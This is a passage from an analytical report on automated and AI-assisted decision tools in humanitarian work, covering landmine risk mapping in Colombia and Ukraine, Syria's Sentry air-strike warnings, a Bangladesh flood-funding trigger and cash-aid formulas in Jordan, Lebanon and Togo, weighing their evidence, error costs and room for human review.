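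The program's budget counts a fixed cost per square and accounts for travel only through a bonus for squares that are close together. It does not directly include travel costs or the safe routes teams need between working areas. Two squares on opposite sides of a gorge would get the full bonus, though a local planner would immediately see that travel between them is difficult. Dulce Rubio considers the clusters more useful than the greedy selection because the greedy one would keep teams on the move, but he reports no distances or working hours for either.

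### The pilots in Colombia and Afghanistan

The Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines, a demining charity, tested RELand in two municipalities that nobody had inspected before. Dulce Rubio and colleagues produced the risk maps and worked with the charity's field teams to check the predictions and draft a first plan. They reported in 2023 that residents of one municipality had asked the teams to prioritise two areas, both of which the model had marked as hazardous. The maps also broadly matched what Colombian demining experts expected. The researchers hoped for the first demining results within six months.

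*Dulce Rubio Develops Tool to Address Landmines* (Folts, 2024) described the test after it had been running for more than a year. In November 2024, Dulce Rubio reported that teams had found three landmines in one of the priority areas, and he expected full results within six months. The researchers do not seem to have published those results. In May 2026, their project page still listed only the 2024 journal article.

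The United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which runs mine action programmes, reported that RELand reduced false alarms and sped up land release in Colombia. It made this claim in *AI innovation transforms mine action*, written when the system was a finalist for a 2025 award, but gave no figures and described no comparison areas. The wording is close to Dulce Rubio's earlier claim about false alarms and clearance time, which came from a simulated ranking of old records, so UNOPS may have been repeating that result.

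The other results may be missing because demining is slow and Colombian survey teams lost much of their funding in 2025, so their absence doesn't show that the pilot failed. But people usually report good results from a pilot sooner than bad ones, which is a reason to be careful with the two findings reported so far.

The map's agreement with residents makes it less likely that the map is badly wrong. The agreement is less impressive than it would be if residents had chosen their areas at random, because they presumably named places where they knew of accidents or armed groups, and RELand also uses past accidents. If the map marked a fifth of the municipality as hazardous, two random areas would both fall in the marked part only 4% of the time. It is unclear whether residents also asked for areas that the model had not marked. The match adds little to the plan, because the residents' request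 was already a good reason to start in those two places.

The three mines can no longer hurt the people living there, but finding them doesn't show how often the model is right. All three may have lain within a few metres of one another, in a single 500-metre square. Dulce Rubio does not report how many squares the teams searched without finding anything, or what they found outside the priority areas. The charity's planners might have sent a team to the same place without the model's map, and there might be more mines in a valley that RELand scored low.

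In Afghanistan, Dulce Rubio worked with UNOPS and the national mine action programme, and the adapted system identified 81 hazardous areas for priority work. He writes that this benefited more than four million people, presumably a count of those who live in or near the areas. The 81 identifications would be evidence of the model's accuracy only once teams had surveyed the areas and reported what was there. UNOPS also credits clearance in Kandahar with over $1 billion of economic development and more than 15,000 jobs, but those estimates come from a separate tool that detects new buildings and farming on cleared land, so they don't show whether RELand chose the right land.

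### A trial with something to compare

In a better test, planners would write down their choices before opening the map. Suppose the planners in one municipality and the model each select 200 squares for the season, and 120 squares are on both lists. The comparison then depends on the 80 squares that only the planners selected and the 80 that only the model selected.

Survey teams would visit all 160 squares in random order, without being told which list a square came from. Technical survey would follow wherever they found signs of contamination, so that the count did not depend on interviews alone. If 10% of the squares on one list and 5% on the other were mined, the trial would need about 435 squares from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 80 squares from each list per municipality, that means six municipalities, and probably a few more because neighbouring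 squares tend to have the same result.

At the Ukrainian price of $6 a hectare for non-technical survey, visiting 870 squares for interviews would cost about $130,000. The technical follow-up would cost far more, but teams would need it only where they found evidence of contamination on the first visit.

Teams could also visit a random sample of squares on neither list, to estimate what the planners and the model both miss. On the 120 shared squares, half the teams could work without seeing the model's score. If the teams that saw the score held fewer interviews in low-ranked squares, the score would be affecting how thoroughly teams survey as well as the order in which they visit squares.

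Follow-up would have to last for years. Armed groups in Colombia are still laying mines, and UNMAS (2025) estimates that the number of Colombians at risk from explosive hazards will rise by 18% in 2026, to about 813,000. A mine found later in a low-scoring square might have been laid after the survey, so investigators would need to estimate its age before concluding that the survey had missed it.

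Surveyors could sometimes guess which list a square came from, since they know where past accidents happened. The trial would also delay visits to some dangerous squares. That delay is easier to defend when teams cannot reach every square in one season and nobody yet knows which order is better.

### GRIT and Ukraine's plan for 2026

Ukraine has by far the largest area to prioritise. Its digital platform, Ground Rehabilitation through Innovation and Technology (GRIT), runs on software from Palantir, an American data analysis company. GRIT mainly estimates where demining would do the most good for the least effort, whereas RELand estimates where mines are likely to be.

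The economy ministry first tested the system in the Kharkiv region. According to dev.ua's *Over 100 datasets from 26 different sources*, the pilot used data about soils, local economic activity, public facilities and population, and tested rankings based on economic, social, environmental and security criteria. If two plots were otherwise identical, the system could rank the one closer to a grain elevator higher. *Humanitarian demining results for October* (2025) lists only "more than 20 datasets", not over 100, for the version presented that December. The lower figure may count sources, or the working version may use less data than the pilot did.

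GRIT scores cadastral plots, the units in which Ukraine registers land ownership. According to Odessa Journal, deputy economy minister Ihor Bezkaravainyi said at the December presentation that one suspect area of about 6 hectares can block 137 plots covering more than 200 hectares, because none of the owners knows whether their land is affected. Each hectare searched there could return over 30 hectares to use. GRIT can also identify suspect land within 5 kilometres of schools where most pupils attend in person.

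These are good reasons to rank land by consequences, and a planner with only a map of past accidents would miss them. But they hold only if the suspect area is real. Mine Action Review reports that new hazardous areas sometimes appear in the national database all at once, with borders that match cadastral plots exactly, which suggests someone drew them at a desk. In January 2026, prosecutors were investigating whether officials had arranged for the state to pay for demining plots that farmers were already working. A false hazardous area could rank very high in GRIT, since it would be easy to clear and might unblock a lot of land.

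The opposite error affects people living beside dense minefields. Difficult ground lowers a plot's priority, so deminers could clear several lightly contaminated wheat fields before a heavily mined field at the edge of a village. That order may produce more grain per deminer, but whether it also prevents more injuries depends on how much weight the ministry gives to safety.

GRIT probably played a limited part in the 2026 plan. Demining organisations had to submit their requested tasks by the end of September 2025, more than two months before the ministry presented the platform. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine transitions to digital planning for humanitarian demining* reports that the National Mine Action Authority saw the platform and, in a separate decision at the same meeting, approved the draft plan. In February 2026 the government gave its Centre of Humanitarian Demining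 until the end of the year to start operating a territorial prioritisation system. Most likely, GRIT helped to rank some farmland within a plan built largely from requests, and the 2027 plan will be its first full use.

The 2026 plan provides for non-technical survey in 134 communities, targeted survey of another 1,936 square kilometres, and clearance of almost 96 square kilometres. By the middle of the year, teams had demined almost 100 square kilometres, or 104.4% of the planned area, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Перевиконання плану розмінування та моніторинг роботи в полях*. This shows that the plan underestimated what teams could do, but not that they worked on more valuable plots than they would have chosen without GRIT.

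Bezkaravainyi says in *Thanks to GRIT, we are transitioning to digital planning in demining* (2026) that data-driven decisions produce better results than traditional methods. He may be right. To test this, regional planners could rank a set of plots before they see GRIT's scores. A year after the plots are released, the ministry could check which ones farmers had returned to use, mostly from satellite images.

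#### The person who makes the final decision

During the Kharkiv pilot, Bezkaravainyi told 112.ua that "the final decision will be made by a person". The procedures also leave decisions to people. The National Mine Action Authority approves the annual plan, and the regional administration has to approve each task a second time before the Mine Action Centre issues an order for it. Organisations complain that this is slow. Some have arrived at a site to find that another state body had already assigned it to someone else.

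However, these approvals cover only plots that reach the plan, so nobody has to sign off on leaving out a low-ranked plot. They also protect against a bad score only if the officials have information that GRIT lacks. A regional administration may know that a road has washed out or that a village has emptied, but an official in Kyiv may know little beyond what the platform displays. The agreement between Palantir and the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine also covers an AI assistant for decision-making in mine action. If officials come to rely on the assistant's summaries, their reasons for overruling the ranking would come from the same system that produced it.

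### Taking land off the total by satellite

Clearance is far too slow for most of the land. In August, the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine (2026) put the potentially affected area at more than 133,000 square kilometres. *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026), published in October, gave 132,000. The older figure of 174,000 is still in circulation and was in the headline of Русецька's July 2026 article, *174 тисячі квадратних кілометрів небезпеки* ("174,000 square kilometres of danger").

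The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Three times Kyiv's area* (2026) reports that the ministry's units demined just over 1,800 hectares in October. At that rate, they would need about 600 years to cover 132,000 square kilometres. Even the State Special Transport Service, one of the largest demining forces in the country, has surveyed and cleared only about 2,300 square kilometres since it began humanitarian work. Survey or desk analysis will have to remove almost all of the land from the total, because most of it probably contains no explosives.

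Progress is also hard to measure. Official figures for land cleared in 2025 include 128 square kilometres in a report under an international weapons convention, 367 square kilometres of farmland, and 886 square kilometres in a total that includes some urgent work around critical infrastructure.

#### Five thousand square kilometres in six weeks

In September 2023, UNDP's *Ukraine fast-tracks mine action efforts with advanced technology* reported that Ukraine's State Emergency Service had used satellite analysis to confirm 5,000 square kilometres as mine-free in six weeks. Croatia and the UN Development Programme had given the service computers and AI software, and the Kyiv School of Economics supported the work. The area equals 20,000 squares of the size RELand uses, or nearly 500 a day, so teams could have visited only a small fraction of them.

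UNDP describes the evidence only as satellite imagery and AI. The analysts presumably looked for signs of farming and for the absence of craters, trenches and fortifications. UNDP gives no error rate, and an image can't show that land is "mine-free". UNDP also forecast that another 50,000 square kilometres could be deemed safe by the end of 2023. Almost three years later, the official total had fallen by only about 41,000 by all methods combined. New fighting may have added some land, but the forecast was evidently far too optimistic.

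The exercise can reasonably be defended because the national total is an estimate of the land that the war may have contaminated, and most of that land was never classed as a suspected hazardous area. At the end of 2024, nearly 106,000 square kilometres were still waiting for a first survey. The database's recorded areas that may contain cluster munitions came to only 540 at the end of 2025. An analyst who removes a field that was listed only because armies fought in its district is correcting an estimate rather than releasing a minefield.

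UNDP wrote that farmers could "now confidently cultivate their lands". A farmer who hears that from the government and a UN agency would probably take the correction as a declaration that the land is safe, however the database classifies it.

Surveyors could have checked the 20,000 squares by visiting 3,000 of them at random. If they found nothing, the share of contaminated squares would very probably be below 0.1%. At $6 a hectare, the visits would have cost about $450,000, while UNDP put the potential savings on clearance at more than $2 billion. Interviews miss some explosives, so teams would also have to search a smaller sample physically. Even a rate of 0.1% would leave 20 contaminated squares, but the government could tell farmers the risk.

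#### Imagery as a reason to visit

Ukraine has since connected satellite imagery more closely to fieldwork. Where the imagery shows cultivated land, survey teams can return, collect other evidence and propose cancelling the land's hazardous designation. The Mine Action Centre checks the data they submit.

Teams cancelled much more land this way once the rules changed. Until 2025, instructions from the Mine Action Centre largely prevented them from cancelling areas with evidence of mines or cluster munitions. In 2025, after a new national land release standard and revised guidance, teams cancelled 98 square kilometres recorded as possibly containing cluster munitions. Nearly half of that land was labelled "confirmed", though possibly because of other kinds of explosive.

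Either the old records greatly exaggerated the danger, or cancellation has become too easy. Teams have cleared many areas that turned out to be empty, which points to the first explanation. A count of explosives later found on cancelled land would settle the question, but Ukraine does not seem to publish one.

People in Ukraine's demining sector told Mine Action Review that national standards have no procedure for validating or accrediting AI systems, so a deminer must still verify land, by hand or with a machine, before final certification. They presented this as an obstacle to useful technology. The requirement also protects people, but only on land recorded in the database as hazardous. It does not seem to apply to fields that analysts remove from the national total before any survey.

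Even a careful reading of the images would miss some errors. An image taken in May cannot show explosives that a drone dropped in June. After an attack, emergency teams often clear only the surface, so a field can look normal with explosives still buried in it. *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) describes mines that detect footsteps through the ground and older munitions fitted with programmable fuses. Humanitarian teams have not yet encountered many of the most dangerous combinations of munition and fuse, because these weapons are mostly in areas where fighting continues. A model trained on land that teams could reach by 2025 may therefore perform worst on the land that becomes accessible next.

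### Gasser's warning and Cowan's case

Practitioners disagree about how much proof a new method needs. Russell Gasser, a consultant, investigated why almost $1 billion of research up to 1998 had produced so little usable demining technology. He saw the same exaggerated claims returning with drones and AI. In his July 2024 editorial, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, he asks whether readers would walk on land that an unproven system had declared safe after one or two trials.

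He accepts that a drone with AI can spot a few types of mine lying on the surface more than 95% of the time, but argues that achieving near-perfect detection of buried and improvised devices would be a monumental task. He also warns that a neural network leaves no audit trail after a serious error, so nobody could be sure of preventing the next one. He wants mine action to reject AI for safety-critical tasks until extensive research has shown it to be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt" and independent specialists have examined the trials. He welcomes AI in supporting roles such as planning, reporting, translation and risk education, but fears that an accident caused by misuse would discredit those too.

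Some of Gasser's evidence does not apply to risk maps. He cites a test in which language models, now long out of date, gave false but plausible answers 3% to 16% of the time. A map that ranks squares for survey doesn't generate text or identify individual mines. Under his own categories, RELand and GRIT are mostly supporting tools.

His point about the audit trail applies much better to the land that Ukraine declared mine-free in 2023. If an explosion injured a farmer there, investigators would need to know which image the analysts used, when the satellite took it and what result the software produced from it.

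Gasser also asks that AI meet the same safety criteria as manual clearance. That is fair for a system that claims to find mines, but one that helps to cancel land is better compared with non-technical survey, which also lacks a well-measured error rate. Surveyors have to show all reasonable effort, which is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If an authority held only software to the higher standard, it could end up keeping the less accurate method.

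James Cowan argues for cancelling land on evidence because fear alone can keep deminers busy on empty fields. HALO's own work in Ukraine supports him. In 2025 its teams cleared 68 areas, about 3.5 square kilometres in total, that the database listed as possibly containing cluster munitions. They found no live submunitions. Some areas did contain fragments, so the original suspicion was not always baseless.

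The evidence for cancellation comes mainly from survey teams. HALO had 65 of them in Ukraine in 2025 and lost twelve to funding cuts in early 2026, along with five clearance teams. A shortage of money makes cancellation attractive but also removes the people who can justify it, and an organisation in that position will be tempted to replace visits with imagery.

Cowan's and Gasser's arguments are both compatible with a map that shows surveyors where to start but doesn't declare land safe. They would be more likely to disagree about a long-ploughed field that no survey team will reach for years. By Cowan's reasoning, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to keep the field under suspicion, while by Gasser's it is on whoever wants to remove the suspicion with an untested method. An audit of the land already removed from suspicion would give both of them better evidence than they have now.

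### What staff already use

Many humanitarian workers have started using AI before such arguments are settled. In mid-2025 the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training organisation, and Data Friendly Space ran an online survey that drew about 2,500 responses from 144 countries. Around 70% of respondents said they used AI daily or weekly, but only about a fifth said their organisation had a formal AI policy.

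People chose whether to answer, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so, which would inflate the first figure. The respondents came from across the humanitarian sector, so the results are weak evidence about mine action in particular. Most everyday use probably involves general chatbots for writing and summarising, the kind of supporting task that Gasser favours. But a planner can easily go from these tasks to using a model to direct a survey, for example by pasting accident reports into a chatbot and asking which of two villages to visit first. The file that reaches the national authority may contain no record of this.

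## Systems that act without review of each case: warnings, funding triggers and aid eligibility

Some humanitarian systems act without anyone judging each case. A siren sounds, a fund pays out or a family's application fails because a number has passed a cut-off. This can be better when harm would come before a person could review the case, or when people have agreed on the rule in advance and mistakes do little harm. Cash programmes that rank families by formula are harder to defend, because they usually have time for a review and a mistake can leave a poor family with nothing.

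### Eight minutes before an air strike

Hala Systems, a social enterprise, launched a warning system called Sentry in north-west Syria in August 2016. Volunteers there already watched for warplanes and passed on warnings by walkie-talkie, and the White Helmets, a civil defence organisation, sounded sirens by hand.

*Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (Hale, Poulson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sentry later worked. Trained observers reported aircraft through a phone app, acoustic sensors detected them, and software searched social media and news sites. Algorithms checked the reports, joined separate sightings into a flight path, and calculated the likely target and arrival time. Within seconds, Sentry sent warnings through sirens, radio stations and messaging channels. Coloured lights in hospitals turned yellow for a plane 25 to 50 kilometres away, red if the hospital itself was probably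 the target, and blue if a nearby strike meant casualties were coming.

The early version may not have been fully automatic. In *Civilian protection through technology*, Uri mentions a monitor who analysed the observations after they reached a central server.

The most detailed accuracy figures come from the developer, Hala Systems. In *Milestone Four* (2016), it estimated that Sentry had given a warning before 58% of air strikes in Idlib province that September, counting general warnings as well as those for a specific sub-district. A third of the strikes came between 7 pm and 6 am, when observers had trouble seeing aircraft. One key observer was also injured and sent no reports for several days.

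Warnings came 7.6 minutes ahead on average, and 82% gave at least five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the notice given, because they cover only warnings that named a target zone and exclude those for circling aircraft, which might attack immediately. They also seem to measure the time until the predicted strike, whether or not a strike followed.

Nobody has published a false alarm rate for Sentry. In its first 60 days, Sentry issued 6,410 warnings and Hala recorded 286 attacks, but the warnings covered a larger area than the attack count did, so the rate can't be calculated from these two figures.

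#### Did it save lives?

Hala's co-founder told Arab News (*Air raid warning tech gives Syrians life-saving minutes*) that 27% fewer people died in air strikes where Sentry was in use, but admitted that reliable statistics were hard to get. The company later put the reduction at 20% for 2019 and 2020, and estimated that the system had saved 106 lives during one grant.

Hale and colleagues evaluated that grant for its funder. They did not check how Hala had calculated the reduction, although elsewhere in the study they treat it as demonstrated. Their own evidence comes mainly from interviews and an earlier survey of 3,033 people. Local partners all said Sentry was faster and more reliable than anything they had used before. Hurras, an organisation that runs schools, said an alarm had come before every attack on its buildings. In the survey, 89% of people who received warnings said they acted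 on them, for example by moving somewhere safer or warning others.

This makes it likely that Sentry prevented some deaths, but it doesn't confirm the 20%. Towns with sirens may also have had more basements, or faced different kinds of attack. Researchers could compare strikes on the same town with and without a warning. They would have to account for the time of day, because Sentry missed more strikes at night, when most people were at home.

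#### Why nobody should check each alarm

A false alarm sends people to a basement for a while, whereas a late warning can kill them. If a reviewer had spent five minutes on each warning, 18% of those in Hala's sample would have arrived too late to help. The reviewer would also have had little to add, because the observers had already seen the plane.

Frequent false alarms have drawbacks. In its first 60 days, Sentry issued an average of about 107 warnings a day across 17 districts. If each warning went to a single district, people heard about six a day, and sheltering for 15 minutes each time would have taken an hour and a half. Hale and colleagues report that people did not always respond properly, especially when warnings were frequent.

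A more sensitive system can therefore protect fewer people. If Sentry warns of 58% of strikes and 89% of people respond, a person has about a 52% chance of being warned and acting on it. If a lower cut-off raised the share of strikes with a warning to 80%, but the extra false alarms reduced the response to 60%, that chance would fall to 48%. Operators can look for this effect in their records and adjust the cut-off between attacks.

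After an alarm, staff at Hurras's schools still chose whether to evacuate or shelter under desks. They based this on the time left, which they could estimate better than a central server could. In the second half of 2021, the schools had 75 alarms and evacuated 18 times.

Reviewing each alarm would not have fixed several of Sentry's problems. The system did not warn of artillery, mortars or missiles, and internet failures could cut it off. Displaced people were less likely to live within earshot of a siren, and those in camps often had no shelter to run to.

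### Money released by a flood forecast

Anticipatory action means releasing aid before a disaster, once a forecast passes a threshold that funders and aid agencies have agreed on. It still receives less than 0.5% of humanitarian funding, according to The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026).

The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, has used this approach on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Under the rule it published in 2021, agencies start preparing when a forecast up to 15 days ahead shows a more than 50% chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge will exceed its one-in-five-year level for three days. They release the money when a forecast up to five days ahead passes the same threshold, or when the water is forecast to rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

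The first activation came in July 2020, under an earlier version of this plan. Forecasts triggered preparations on 4 July and the release of aid on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund provided $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used part of it to send about 23,000 households the equivalent of $53 each by mobile phone, and other agencies distributed supplies such as animal feed and hygiene kits.

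Ashley Pople and colleagues later surveyed households that had received the cash and similar ones that had not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly terms. The cash was not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also mainly compared early cash with no cash, so it provides weaker evidence that the same $53 would have helped less after the flood.

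Such evaluations were unusual at the time. Spencer (2021) interviewed more than 70 experts for *Humanitarian AI* and concluded that the effect of predictive tools in humanitarian work was still unclear, partly because few agencies shared the results of their pilots.

People made the important judgements before the river rose. They chose the gauge, the probability threshold, the districts and the size of the payment, and they could test the threshold against years of past floods. With a 50% threshold and well-calibrated forecasts, about half of the activations close to the threshold will be false alarms. That is tolerable because a false alarm still gives $53 to a poor family on a flood plain. A missed flood is worse, but families can still receive ordinary relief afterwards.

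An official could have reviewed the forecast in July without losing all the benefit. Unlike the case for automatic sirens, the case for automatic release therefore rests mainly on the risk that funders would spend those few days arguing or waiting for certainty. Even with the rule, a village can flood while the gauge stays below the threshold, and a family missing from the payment list gets nothing however good the forecast is.

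### Why similar rules have not worked for war

In September 2018 the World Bank, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross announced the Famine Action Mechanism, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon as technical partners. It was meant to link famine forecasts to funding arranged in advance. The World Bank later developed forecasting models, but no fund seems to have paid out automatically based on their forecasts.

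Conflict models predict continuing violence much better than new outbreaks, but early funding would be most valuable before an outbreak. The data also arrive late, and ACLED's first count for a week can be only about half the final one. A rule that released money once the count passed a threshold might therefore pay out long after people had fled.

Flood triggers also have the advantage that the rule doesn't affect the river's level. With a conflict trigger, an armed group that knew the threshold could stage attacks to bring cash into a district it taxes, and a government could block reporting to keep the count low. An agency that announced a forecast of violence by a country's army might also lose permission to work there.

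In a 2020 paper on extending forecast-based aid to conflict, Marie Wagner and Catalina Jaime discuss the political risks of forecasting violence itself. They see more immediate promise in acting on forecasts of floods and other natural hazards in countries at war. This approach keeps a measurable trigger for releasing aid, although fighting can stop the aid from arriving.

The Start Network, a group of aid agencies, provides money early but without an automatic trigger. A member can raise an alert about an expected crisis, such as election violence, and people from the member agencies decide within days whether to fund a response. They can consider information that a threshold would leave out, such as a rumour, a troop movement or a cancelled negotiation. But they can also hesitate, or favour a crisis that their own organisations know well.

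### How Takaful ranks families

Jordan's government launched the Takaful cash programme in 2019 with World Bank support. Takaful later became the main part of the country's Unified Cash Transfer programme. According to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024), a national registry that connects more than 30 institutions made it possible to rank applicants by poverty.

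Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes a two-stage selection process. The National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, first checks basic conditions, such as whether the applicant is Jordanian and the household is below the official poverty line. It excludes families that own a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200).

A formula then ranks the remaining households by income and wealth, which it estimates from 57 indicators, including family size, illness, livestock, type of housing, and use of water and electricity. Staff visit some homes to check the data. The fund enrols the poorest households first until no places are left. In 2022, families received between 40 and 136 dinars a month.

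In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Even a perfect ranking would have turned away at least 280,000, many of them poor. Some of the hardship that Human Rights Watch found therefore comes from the budget. Other problems come from the data and the formula:

| What the formula uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Electricity use | High use counts as a sign of wealth, but poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances |
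| An older car | It lowers a family's chances, even if the family needs it to fetch water |
| Government records | One man's records still showed a car 15 days after he had transferred it |
| Household size | Only Jordanian members count, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children is usually a household of one |
| Declared income | The online form rejected expenses that were too far above income |

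A father of four who had lost his job told Human Rights Watch that he declared an income of 300 dinars, which he did not have, to get past an error message and apply. The aid formula uses declared income when it is higher than the formula's own estimate, so the false figure could have made his family look too well off to qualify.

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with people who had applied for Takaful. These interviews are enough to show how the errors happen, but not how common they are. Many applicants also had to guess why they were rejected, because the fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights.

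#### The replies

The National Aid Fund said that no single indicator excludes a family, apart from the limits on newer cars and larger businesses, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. It said applicants could declare expenses up to about 20% above their income, a limit it introduced because many people reported high expenses and no income. It kept the weights secret because they were for internal use and "constantly changing".

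The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty. In an undated fact sheet, the Bank estimates that the unified programme reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021, more than any other item in the government's budget. The Bank also describes the automated score as an advantage because it "eliminates human decision" from the calculation, and says applicants can see their scores and the reasons for exclusion.

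Both sides can be right about what they measured, because a formula can direct most of the money to poor families and still reject some of the poorest for bad reasons. It is also understandable to want to limit human discretion where people suspect favouritism. One couple told Human Rights Watch that during a virtual home visit an interviewer asked them to show "something messy" as proof of need. But a formula with secret weights doesn't remove the suspicion. Nine of the people interviewed believed that connections or corruption affected who was chosen, though Human Rights Watch could not verify this.

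#### What an appeal can correct

The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It said it had responded to 98% of grievances, but this doesn't show how many decisions the fund changed. One woman's appeal failed without an explanation. Her four children were not citizens, so the formula had treated her as living alone.

According to the World Bank, applicants can complain about errors in their data, which the fund then checks and corrects. This helps a man whose old car is still in his name, but not a family whose electricity bill is recorded accurately and is high because the flat is cold. To help that family, the fund would have to change the formula or let staff overrule it.

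Many people may never appeal. In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 67% of applicants did not know that Takaful had a helpline. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, which allowed roughly four and a half minutes per call in an eight-hour day. When the number of places is fixed, a successful appeal either needs extra money or takes a place from another family.

The fund could still review appeals properly with the 107 employees it had assigned to Takaful. If a review takes half an hour, all 107 would need almost a year to check all 400,000 applications, but only about 12 weeks to check 100,000 appeals. The fund could also visit a random sample of rejected households to find errors among people who don't appeal.

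#### Takaful since 2023

The unified programme has grown to 198,868 households, with average payments of about 92 dinars a month, according to the Jordan Times, citing the fund's annual report for 2025. The fund surveyed 36,866 households in the field and said it had fully addressed all complaints. The published figures do not show how many of the surveyed households it had rejected, or how many decisions the complaints reversed.

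In 2024 the government also approved the use of the registry behind the ranking for five more services, including health insurance, energy support and help for disabled people. According to the National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025), people will apply for five services only through a new public entry point to the registry. A family could then lose several kinds of help at once because of a wrong record, although correcting it might restore them all.

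A related social registry was due by the end of 2025, but its expected launch slipped to June 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*. The government had also begun temporary arrangements for handling complaints during the transition.

### Aid formulas in Lebanon and Togo

In Lebanon, UN agencies have used a formula to decide which Syrian refugee households receive cash and food aid. The model, which Onur Altındağ and colleagues described in 2021, predicts how much a household spends, using facts that aid agencies already record, such as the age and sex of its members. In a blind test on households surveyed after the model was finished, it performed about as well as the usual scorecard, which requires a survey of every household. Using existing records saves money and spares families an interview. But two families with the same recorded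 facts get the same prediction, even if one receives money from a relative abroad and the other owes its landlord money.

Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used automated estimates to decide who received aid during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country had no complete register of poor households. They used satellite-based estimates to choose the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative areas. A model then estimated each mobile subscriber's spending from patterns of phone use, and people whose estimated spending was below $1.25 a day qualified for payments by phone.

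In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Emily Aiken and colleagues measured exclusion errors, in which the system turns away poor people. The phone model made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government had considered. It would have made 9% to 35% more than a full household register, which Togo did not have. The model was therefore a reasonable choice in an emergency, but it did not justify delaying work on a better register.

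A phone-based score is also harder to appeal than a formula like Takaful's. A Jordanian applicant can prove that he has sold his car, but a Togolese farmer could hardly show that her pattern of calls misrepresented her income. Someone without a phone has no score to dispute.

An opinion article in The National describes two Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who lost their food rations. One got hers back within a day because a chatbot passed her case to a person who could restore them. The other, an elderly man who could not update his biometric record, found nobody to ask. Two cases don't show how often either outcome occurs, but they suggest that people need a quick way to reach someone with the authority to reverse an automated decision.

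### Where automatic action is easier to defend

| | Sentry | Jamuna flood rule | Takaful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly | Time in a shelter, some loss of trust | Cash for poor families who are not flooded | A place goes to a better-off family |
| Cost of failing to act | Deaths and injuries | Hunger and debt until other aid arrives | Months without support |
| Time available | Minutes | Days, after months of planning | Weeks or longer |
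| Quality of data | Trained observers, weaker at night | River measurements and tested forecasts | Broad but sometimes outdated records |
| Reversibility | People can leave the shelter; deaths are permanent | Later aid can repair some of the harm | Back payments could help, but not undo missed meals |
| Chance to contest | None in time, but people can ignore an alarm | Little chance to dispute the forecast | Appeals can correct data, but the weights are secret |

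The strongest argument for automatic warnings is that there is little time for review. That hardly applies to Takaful, because a family's poverty usually lasts long enough for someone to look at a disputed case. The better argument for Takaful's formula is the number of applicants. It is reasonable to rank so many people automatically at first, but doubtful rejections still need a proper review.

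The systems also differ in how soon anyone learns of a mistake. If Sentry misses a strike, residents know within minutes, and the operators can look for the cause. If the Jamuna stays low after a payout, the gauge shows it within days. A family that Takaful wrongly rejects may disappear from the fund's data, so the fund could use the same formula for years without finding the error.

Declaring land safe because of a low risk score or a satellite image is more like Takaful's rejections than Sentry's alarms, because there is usually time to send someone to check and a mistake can stay hidden for years. It is harder to defend than Takaful's rejections in one respect, because a farmer whose field has wrongly lost its hazard status has no reason to complain until someone finds a mine, while a family that loses its cash payment knows something has gone wrong and can appeal.
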